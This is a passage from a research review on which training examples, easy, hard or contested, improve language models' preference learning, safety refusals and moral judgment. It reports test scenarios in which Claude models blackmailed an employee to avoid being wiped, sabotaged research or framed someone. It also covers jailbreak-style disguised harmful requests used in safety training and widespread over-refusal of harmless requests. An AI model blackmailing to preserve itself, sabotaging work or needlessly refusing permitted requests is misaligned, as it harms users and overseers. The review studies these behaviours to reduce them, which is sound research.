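The first test makes it unlikely that most of the difficult pairs had wrong labels, but a substantial minority could have. If a quarter were wrong, reversing all the labels would correct one for every three it spoiled. The paper's own examples also suggest that some labels were wrong. In one of the most difficult pairs, the prompt asked for punctuation in a short travel headline. The rejected answer supplied only the headline, while the answer labeled better went on to describe the scenery. Gao and colleagues call the very hardest examples "likely mislabeled".

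The labels looked correct around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline. Prompts there included adding two very large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. In the easiest pairs, the better answer was sensible and the worse one imitated an overexcited child. The experiment shows the effect of training on data with errors and tasks too advanced for the model. It provides little evidence about moral disagreement, since none of these examples is a contested case.

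Win rate also measures general answer quality, as judged by another model, rather than knowledge of norms. A model could win more comparisons without getting better at telling when a promise is binding. Filtering lowered scores on a test of school mathematics, a drop that the win rate did not show. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after training on all the pairs and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points. Removing every norm example that a model finds difficult might likewise improve its everyday answers while weakening its handling of close cases, and a test of general quality would not detect the loss.

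### What larger models could learn from

The best share of the data to keep depended on model size. For three Qwen 2.5 models trained on the smaller dataset, it was 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. If the share kept growing by the same amount with each doubling in size, it would reach 100% at about 70 billion parameters.

That extrapolation is rough because it rests on three models of one family, and each percentage is the peak of a curve fitted to scattered results. Mislabelled pairs don't become useful to a larger model, so the share might level off before it reaches 100%. Still, the trend suggests that developers of very large models have less reason to discard the hard pairs in a dataset like this one. They should also measure difficulty on the model they intend to train. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that a 3-billion-parameter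 model had ranked by difficulty, it did slightly worse than with its own ranking.

Greater capacity would not settle contested cases, however, because there the disagreement is between people.

### Difficult pairs under a different training method

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, confirmed that difficult pairs can do harm, but attributed part of the harm to the DPO loss. They called a pair difficult if its two answers had received similar quality ratings. When they trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, answer quality fell as difficulty increased.

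The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely. This happens, for example, if training halves the probability of the better answer and cuts that of the worse one to a tenth of its earlier value. The problem seems to occur especially when the two answers are very similar. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for the easy pairs, then switched to ordinary supervised fine-tuning for the difficult ones, so that the model learned to imitate the better answer. With this change, the difficult pairs improved the results.

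A developer could treat close legal cases the same way. Two opinions on a close case may be almost equally good, so training a model to favour one and avoid the other could teach it little or even do harm. The better opinion could still be a good example for the model to imitate.

The two teams were partly studying different pairs. Gao and colleagues had found that the difference in ratings poorly predicted their own measure of difficulty.

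Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Gao's team. They ranked pairs by the reward gap in a separate model that had already gone through preference training, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. Models trained on this tenth outperformed models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of comparisons, and keeping 10–15% of the pairs worked best. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which they say changes a model most where it is unsure. The size of each adjustment depends on a factor that is 0.5 when the gap is zero but only about 0.02 when the gap is 4.

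This argument resembles the one for litigated deliveries near the deadline, where uncertain verdicts were the most informative. But it assumes that the labels are right. Qi and colleagues ranked pairs with negative gaps, where the scoring model rated the rejected answer higher, as the most difficult, and a wrong label can also produce a negative gap. UltraFeedback was among their four datasets, so the choice of data does not fully explain why they disagree with Gao's team. The scoring model might explain the disagreement, because the pairs that a model rates as difficult after preference training could be quite different from those that partly trained copies of the target model get wrong.

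### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Hard examples have helped more consistently where the right answer is not in dispute. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on reasoning problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy problems.

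The model learns by comparing its attempts at a problem, so it learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a mixture of successes and failures in 99% of cases, while a problem that it solves 98% or 2% of the time gives a mixture in only 15%. The most useful problems are therefore hard ones that the model sometimes solves. This could explain why *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), which used the same method on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, found that training on only the easier problems worked as well as training on all of them.

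*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) isolates the effect of the share of hard examples by keeping the amount of training data constant. The task was to translate text using the correct specialist terms. The model got 78.7% of the terms right when trained with no hard examples and 89.9% when trained with only hard examples. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that gain. A standard measure of overall translation quality was lowest when all the examples were easy and barely changed among the mixtures that contained hard examples.

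The best mixture also depended on what the training data covered. The gain from hard examples was largest for Russian, which the terminology data did not include. For German, which was closest to the languages in the data, a mixture with 75% hard examples did slightly better than hard examples alone.

A program can check whether a translation contains the right term, much as it can check whether a delivery met its deadline. Cases near the boundary of a clear rule might therefore help a model in the same way. The translation result is weaker evidence about contested cases, where another court might have reached the opposite verdict.

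### Training a model to refuse harmful requests

Safety training is a closer comparison because the model has to apply a norm, which is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Some models refuse too much. For example, they won't tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program, because the words resemble a violent request. Sceptics worry that hard cases distort a model's judgment, and researchers can test this by training a model on hard cases and counting how often it then wrongly refuses ordinary requests.

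Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, varied the share of hard examples in alignment data for two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They started from 5,000 harmful requests that people or programs had disguised, for example as role-play, to get past a model's safeguards. For each request, they generated 64 answers from the model, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. They measured a request's difficulty by the share of its answers that were voted harmful. They kept the 2,388 requests that the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, answered harmfully some but not all of the time. They then paired each request with one of the model's own safe answers to make a training example.

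One version of the model trained on the hardest half of these requests and another on a random half. Two more versions trained on the same harmful requests, alternated one to one with harmless look-alikes that had the same kind of disguise and were paired with helpful answers. A control version trained only on plain harmless requests.

| Training data (8B model) | Harmful answers to disguised attacks | Refusal of harmless look-alikes (two tests) | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
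|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22% and 20% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless requests only | 12.8% | 32% and 28% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 84% and 80% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 79% and 74% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49% and 51% | 14.3% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30% and 40% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful requests alone made the model much safer, but it then refused about a third of plain harmless requests. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, of which 10 are disguised attacks and the rest are plain and harmless, training on the hardest half would prevent about one harmful answer and cause roughly 2,750 additional refusals. Including look-alikes in the mixture would reduce the additional refusals to about 1,000. These numbers do not determine which model is better, because a single harmful answer could matter more than many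 needless refusals.

Training on the random half of the harmful requests, which included many easier ones, produced almost as much over-refusal as training on the hardest half, so difficulty was not the main cause. Neither training set included any requests that the model should answer.

Difficulty mattered more once the training data included harmless look-alikes. Training on the hardest half then gave better protection against attacks, while training on the random half led to fewer refusals of look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to make finer distinctions from the random half's wider range of harmful requests. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off. It refused 90–94% of look-alikes after training on harmful requests alone and 52–72% after training on a mixture.

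Refusals of plain harmless requests also fell by more than half, even though the mixture contained no such requests. Training on cases just on the permitted side of the line therefore helped with ordinary cases too, but the 8B model still refused plain requests about three times as often as before. Adding plain requests to the mixture might have reduced these refusals further, but the experiment did not test this. It also covered only one family of models, and the team had already seen how the difficulty of the harmful requests was distributed when it decided to report results after half of them.

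### Which safety examples to add, and how many

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a narrow task, such as answering medical questions, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. A common remedy is to add some safety examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which safety examples work best, using three models and seven tasks.

A preliminary experiment compared training on harmful prompts that a model already refused with training on those it answered unsafely. Every prompt was paired with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the prompts differed. In all three models, training on the prompts the model had got wrong led to fewer harmful answers. This supports the idea behind hard-example mining, at least where the correct response is always to refuse.

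Their full method, DataRx, ranks examples more finely by using the model's internal activity to estimate how much closer the dataset's safe answer is to a refusal than the model's own answer is. It selects the examples with the largest difference. The team added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The following results for Llama 3 8B are averages over the seven tasks.

| Safety examples added | Harmful answers, with examples from BeaverTails | Harmful answers, with examples from Aegis |
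|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random selection | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals spread evenly across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx selection | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding a random sample of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made the model far less safe than adding nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. DataRx selects only from harmful prompts paired with refusals, which already removes many bad examples, so comparing it with random selection exaggerates the value of choosing difficult ones. The method in the third row is a fairer comparison because it also starts from refusals. DataRx still did better, but by a smaller margin.

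In the mathematics task, adding more safety examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A few examples from Aegis made them much safer, but adding more sometimes increased the share of harmful answers again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the models learned those patterns instead of the broader norm. Safer models also generally refused more harmless prompts. A recommended percentage of hard examples would therefore be of little use without information about how reliable and varied the examples are.

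### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal also appears when easy cases greatly outnumber harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also over-refused more often, rejecting more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

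Their explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts:

change in the chance of refusing prompt *x*′ ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt in the training example, and *K* measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes throughout training. Each example of refusing a harmful prompt therefore also made the model more likely to refuse a look-alike, and 20,000 examples of unrelated instructions did not prevent this.

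The obvious remedy is to add look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data. Lu and colleagues compared this with a two-stage method called contrastive refinement. The first stage adjusts the model's internal representations without training it to answer or refuse anything. It moves 250 look-alikes away from 500 harmful prompts, with the strongest push for those that are hardest to tell apart. The second stage is ordinary safety training. The table gives results on 1,319 look-alikes from OR-Bench, a test set the team had not used for training.

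| Model | Measure | Ordinary safety training | With look-alikes added | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Look-alikes answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Look-alikes answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Look-alikes answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
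| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding look-alikes alone helped one of the three models on this test. Contrastive refinement helped all three, with little or no loss of safety. But it slightly reduced scores on several knowledge tests, and for the two larger models, a judge preferred the answers from ordinary safety training a little more often.

Adding look-alikes worked better for Gupta and colleagues, perhaps because they used one look-alike for every harmful request. Their training examples and one of their two look-alike tests also came from the same collection, which could have inflated the improvement.

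Two other papers support training on cases from both sides of the line between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that most harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse have internal representations close to those of harmful prompts, and used such harmless prompts for preference training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse some requests about political persuasion but answer others. Training on paired examples from both sides of the line reduced wrongful refusals, but the model then answered slightly more of the requests it should have refused.

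### How closely over-refusal resembles the problem with court records

These experiments confirm part of the sceptics' worry, that a model trained only on breaches can start to classify ordinary conduct as a breach. But court records are only loosely comparable to the training sets that produced the worst over-refusal, because in those sets refusing was always right, while courts rule both for and against defendants. Court records are more like the mixtures that included harmless look-alikes. A model trained on judgments might therefore be less one-sided than one trained only on harmful requests, though it would still lack examples of conduct that nobody would dispute.

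A model can refuse a request without classifying it as a norm violation. Safety training may teach it to refuse when in doubt, even if it would classify the same request as harmless when asked directly. Over-refusal would then reflect excessive caution rather than a false belief about what people usually ask for. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the model classify the requests as well as respond to them.

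Most of the prompts in these experiments are difficult for models but easy for people, who would readily agree, for example, that stopping a computer program is harmless. The results therefore apply much more to difficult examples and boundary cases than to contested ones.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out another weakness in the usual tests of over-refusal. Because they check each prompt separately, they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether a small change in wording would reverse its answer. After training, a model could answer more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, yet still answer one wording of a request and refuse another.

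## What models learn from ethical dilemmas and from everyday moral judgments

In the refusal experiments, people could usually tell at once which requests were harmful. Developers have also trained models on ethical dilemmas, where a thoughtful person may hesitate. The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on a small set of conversations about difficult decisions nearly eliminated its misbehavior in tests that looked quite different from those conversations.

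The tests use fictional scenarios. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. In two other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across the three tests.

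Kutasov and colleagues blame the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations where the model acts on its own. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This complicates the hope that general text will supply the ordinary conduct missing from court records, because it may supply dramatic behavior instead.

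### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The team first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant rejected the unethical option, totalling about 30 million tokens (word fragments). Training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

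The team then generated the assistant's answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and respect established rules. It removed the instruction before training the model on the answers. With the best instruction, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

Two published excerpts suggest what the added instruction changed. In one, written without it, an assistant that inspects ships decides not to sabotage a rival system, but most of its analysis is about the rival's safety record. In the other, written with the instruction, an assistant explains that altering performance data would be falsification, adds that its managers are using an unfair measure, and plans to object through the proper channels.

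The difference between 15% and 3% seems to come from the reasons the assistant gave. It can't come from the difficulty of the cases, because both sets of transcripts contained the same kind of temptation and the assistant resisted it in both. The reasons appeared in the visible answer because the team had switched off the model's separate thinking mode.

A collection of court outcomes resembles the less effective set because it contains decisions without reasons. Judicial opinions do contain reasons, but these may not be the real ones, as was probably the case with Holleman's headman. The Anthropic experiment did not test what a model learns from a correct decision with a misleading explanation.

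### How Anthropic made the difficult-advice data

The most efficient training set moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. Someone asks for advice about a situation in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the conversations in roughly these steps:

1. It divides Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, into separate principles.
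2. For each principle, it invents situations in which a user faces a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. It drafts the user's message, then reviews and rewrites it.
4. It answers the message while following an added instruction to respect the constitution.
5. It rereads the whole conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid says attackers are exploiting a rule requiring human approval before any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to choose a number. It asks what caused the accident, suggests allowing automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse,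 and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving machines more authority.

The table compares the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training data | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with better reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
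| The same, scaled up (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (about 3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the user's message | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of the answer | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, illustrates the danger of training on scenarios too similar to the test. It was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

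### The missing comparison with easy advice

These figures seem to favour hard cases, but the design cannot separate the effect of difficulty from other differences between the advice data and the test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report no control group trained on easy advice. In the advice data, the user, not the AI, faced the decision, the format was a conversation instead of a task, the topics were different, and Claude had rewritten each answer with the constitution in view.

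The conversations in the last row of the table also had difficult situations, and their answers came from a model instructed to respect the constitution, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%. Difficulty was not enough, and the final rewriting accounts for almost all of the benefit.

Good reasoning may still work best when the case is difficult, since an easy question may need so little reasoning that a model learns nothing from the answer. To find out, a developer could collect 3 million tokens of advice on easy questions, such as whether to tell a landlord that the rent will be late, and put the answers through the same rewriting. If misbehaviour again fell to about 1%, difficulty would not have mattered, but if it fell only to 15%, the argument for dilemmas would be much stronger.

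Some of Anthropic's other experiments suggest that material other than dilemmas can also work. The team trained models on about 12,000 invented stories in which an AI behaves well. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary, if challenging, conversations with users. Adding the stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These experiments had different starting points from those in the table, so we cannot use them to judge whether stories or advice work better.

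More varied training data also helped. The team took its existing training conversations, in which users make harmful requests, and added more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Although the requests stayed the same and were no harder to judge, mixing in these versions produced a small but significant improvement on the tests.

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI agent should not blackmail an employee, so the tests are easy cases in the sense used here, although they were difficult for the model. The power-grid conversation is closer to a contested case, since competent engineers could disagree about the limit. But the assistant leaves the limit open and teaches something less controversial, that the people responsible should make such decisions. The experiment therefore shows that discussing unclear situations can strengthen a model's adherence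 to a fairly clear norm. It provides no evidence that a model benefits from learning one side's answer to a contested question.

The three tests also don't measure whether training on dilemmas distorts how a model interprets ordinary life. A model that treated every request from a manager as a possible sign of misconduct could still score 0% on all of them. Anthropic also used its own methods to test its own models, mostly from two of its smaller lines, and says other developers may get different results.

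### Teaching a model to take one side

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a model on verdicts in contested cases. They started from MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. Its makers had asked several people which action was morally better, then divided the scenarios into clear ones, where everyone chose the same action, and ambiguous ones. An and Du used only the 680 ambiguous scenarios because they wanted to see training change the model's decisions, and there is little to change where the answer is obvious.

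They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about each scenario three times, once under each of three moral theories. In utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most good. In deontology, it is the one that fulfils one's duties, and in virtue ethics, it is what a person of good character would do. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Claude favoured killing him when reasoning as a utilitarian and sparing him under the other two theories.

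For the main training, An and Du removed every scenario on which the three theories agreed, which cut the dataset from 680 scenarios to 171. They used 119 of these for training and another 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for each theory, using the GRPO method described earlier. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 for being unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory.

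The results are on a scale on which the three theories' scores add up to 1:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian answers | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological answers | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement over the starting score. The scale exaggerates differences. It takes the share of cases in which the model chose each theory's action, *s*, and converts it with the formula

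score = e^(*s*/τ) / (sum of e^(*s*/τ) over the three theories)

where τ sets how strongly the formula magnifies a lead. If τ were 0.1, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 80% of cases and each of the others in 40% would score 0.96. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because two theories often favour the same action.) The table also gives the best scores reached at any point in training, as measured on the 50 test scenarios themselves. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined.

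Even so, about a hundred contested cases were enough to change how a small model decided similar cases it had not seen. People disagree about these cases, but each copy of the model was trained on one consistent set of answers, Claude's reading of one theory. The result is reason for caution as well as optimism, because whoever chooses the answers to the contested cases in a training set may also determine how the model decides many others.

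An and Du did not test the trained models on MoralChoice's clear scenarios, so we don't know whether the utilitarian model would still keep an ordinary promise when breaking it would do slightly more good.

### Rewarding good arguments about dilemmas

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet did run such a check in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). Their training data had no correct verdicts. They extracted dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to confirm that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

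This test does not guarantee that a case is contested. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child cannot both keep the promise and save the child, but nearly everyone agrees on what to do. The researchers acknowledge that their check cannot represent one duty outweighing another.

The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and judged which answer in every pair argued better. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training then favoured the answers that won these comparisons.

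The team then tested the model on three sets of questions it had not trained on: 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, 709 fables, and MoralChoice.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
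| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. It used "must" and "should" more often and hedged less, but if two flatmates each described the same quarrel, it would still often tell both that they were right. It also accepted the premise of a question slightly more often. For example, if someone asked how to make a selfish sister apologise, it might give advice without addressing whether she was selfish. When a larger model rescored the answers, the rate was much higher than in the first scoring, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

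After training only on dilemmas, the model classified 3 of 587 clear scenarios as irresolvable, compared with 5 before training, and its verdicts on clear scenarios became slightly more stable. This counts against the sceptics' concern that such training might make a model treat clear cases as dilemmas. The model's accuracy on fables fell, which supports the sceptics, although finding the moral of a fable tests interpretation as much as norms.

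Examples placed in the prompt had larger side effects than training. With four randomly chosen examples before each question, the untrained model labeled 103 of the 587 clear scenarios irresolvable. Those examples came from clear scenarios, so a model can misclassify easy cases without being shown any hard ones.

The decisive style probably came from the reward rather than the dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with artificial dilemmas and saw most of the same changes in style. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept whatever the user has said because that is the easiest way to reach one. But they trained no version on easy cases and trained each version only once, so the experiment cannot show what the dilemmas contributed.

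### How moral datasets chose their cases

Earlier collections of moral judgments also differed in how much disagreement they included. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided contested items in ETHICS, which they presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). They took some of its longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed. A model can learn widely shared verdicts from such data, but not which cases people disagree about.

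Lourie, Le Bras and Choi took the opposite approach to similar material in *Scruples* (2021) and kept the cases that divided people. They collected about 32,000 real-life anecdotes and 625,000 judgments of them. The divisive cases give a model evidence about disagreement if the labels record it.

Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgments drawn from several existing datasets, including ETHICS and *Scruples*. This mixture covers far more of ordinary life than any set of dilemmas. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare different shares of easy and contested cases, so we cannot infer from Delphi's performance which share works best.

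Agreement among voters does not make a story typical. People post on the forum because they have argued with someone or doubt their own conduct. They don't usually post about uneventful things, such as returning a borrowed drill on time. A post on which 95% of voters agree is an easy case, but it still began with a dispute or a doubt, so it is not one of Holleman's trouble-less cases. Filtering the posts for agreement therefore removes the contested cases but does not add the uneventful ones.

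### Everyday dilemmas and runaway trolleys

The forum is still a much better guide to everyday moral problems than philosophers' examples. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin and colleagues analysed about 369,000 of its posts and 11 million comments. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe one another because of their relationship, which psychologists had studied relatively little. Commenters condemned dishonesty most widely. Dilemmas also varied with how close the people were, and politeness mattered more between strangers or distant acquaintances.

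A survey of 510 Americans suggested that the findings were not unique to Reddit. A developer can use the findings to decide which subjects a set of everyday cases should cover, such as obligations to relatives and friends. However, the developer cannot use them to estimate how often people follow any norm, because people who met those obligations without a quarrel had no reason to post.

In the trolley problem, a classic philosophical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Researchers have adapted it to self-driving cars by asking whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that such cases are too contrived to guide engineering or policy, because a car would rarely face exactly two fatal options, detect that it did, and still have enough control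 to choose between them.

A defender of trolley cases could point out that ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that keeps further from a cyclist moves closer to oncoming traffic, and over millions of journeys this affects who gets hurt. Trolley cases can show how people weigh one person's safety against another's, but they leave out what a driver mostly needs to know, such as how much room to leave and when to slow down.

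The objection does not apply to every hard case. The driving planner that improved after training on the hardest tenth of its scenes learned from situations that vehicles recorded on real roads.

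## What happens when models learn from or consult court decisions

Defenders of using court decisions can answer the worry about distortion by saying that a language model already learns about ordinary life from general text, and disputes only add detail. In diaries, travel guides and novels, most people pay for their coffee and return what they borrow. Law students also learn from disputes, and few conclude that most contracts end in court.

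This answer works only if general text gives a reasonably accurate picture and later training leaves that picture intact.

### What general text shows about ordinary life

*Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) argues that models trained on general text could help courts find out what people commonly expect. Judges need this information to apply standards such as "reasonable care", and surveys and expert witnesses are often expensive. As evidence that text reflects society, the paper cites research on word embeddings, which represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. "Nurse" and "librarian" were closer to "female", while "engineer" and "carpenter" were closer to "male". The strength of these associations correlated at 0.50 with real gender differences in employment, although nobody had given the program employment figures.

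A correlation of 0.50 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the text was only loosely related to employment. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren do not treat a model's answers as definitive and warn that careless use could entrench historical bias.

One reason for the loose fit is that people rarely write down what is too obvious to mention. The computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem, known as reporting bias, in 2013. Suppose that 100,000 customers pay for their coffee and 10 leave without paying. If people write about one in ten of the thefts and one in 10,000 of the payments, they will produce one mention of theft and ten of payment. A model that relied on these mentions would estimate that 9% of customers leave without paying, when the true figure is 0.01%. General text therefore has its own selection problem, and adding more of it would not correct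 the estimate.

But people also write about norms directly. A guidebook may say in one sentence whether to pay at the counter or at the table, and a model can learn the norm from that sentence without reading about any payments. Reporting bias is therefore a greater problem for base rates than for verdicts. This bias may also help explain the behaviour that Anthropic's researchers attributed partly to science fiction, since people write far more stories about dangerous AI systems than about ones that do routine work correctly.

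Later training can also change how a model uses words. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) criticises judges who consult chatbots about the meaning of words, as one US judge did with "landscaping" in a case about an in-ground trampoline. Curl and colleagues object that after a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further on examples from a small and unusual group of writers or from other models, and people consult this later version. ChatGPT uses the word "delve" much more often than the average American, which they trace to the Nigerian and Kenyan workers who supplied much of its later training data.

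They also object that a company could change its model's answers to suit its own interests. This risk matters less to a developer who controls the training than to a judge who does not.

Curl and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, and favoring one word is very different from having a mistaken view of contracts. But they point out that as few as several dozen examples can teach a model to follow instructions and be polite. If so little data can change how a model answers, a few thousand judgments might also have a large effect, however much the model has read about ordinary life. The model could keep its earlier knowledge but stop using it.

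### Do models judge reasonableness as ordinary people do?

One way to check what models have learned is to compare their judgments with those of people without legal training. In law, someone is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how lay people decide this. Participants' judgments consistently depended on what other people do and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost, which legal textbooks emphasise.

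If lay people judge someone careless for doing less than others do, a learner needs to know what others do to predict the verdict, which makes the lack of a base rate in court records more serious.

Arbel (2025) repeated one of Jaeger's experiments with seven language models in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Each model read four stories about accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution. The stories varied in whether 90% or 10% of people take the precaution and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The model judged whether the person was negligent and how confident it was, and the two answers were combined into a score on a 21-point scale. Each story went to a new session, so the model could not make its answers consistent across stories. In half of the sessions, Arbel also told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner. The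 table shows how much each change to the story raised the negligence score.

| Change to the story | People | Models playing a person | Models answering as themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

When playing a person, six of the seven models gave more weight to what others do than to cost, as people do. But the models reacted more strongly than people to changes in either factor, especially cost. When they answered as themselves, cost mattered almost as much as common practice.

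Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal sources that cost should matter, and so give it more weight than lay people do. That would be a mild case of the distortion that sceptics fear, in which specialist writing outweighs what ordinary people think. But the effect of cost on the human participants, 1.11 points, was not statistically significant, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real concern with cost. Arbel proposes a larger human study.

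In a second experiment, a customer wants reward points and plans to give whatever he buys to charity. The shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he consented more fully when told that lie. This is the opposite of what legal doctrine would predict. Seven of the eight models in this experiment ranked consent the same way, which suggests that they were not just repeating legal doctrine.

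The models nevertheless gave much lower consent ratings than people did. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 after the lie about the points and 3.68 after the lie about the product, while the models gave 2.42 and 2.08. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to judge that someone consented. If that is right, later training has changed a judgment that the models might otherwise have learned from general text, as Curl and colleagues would expect.

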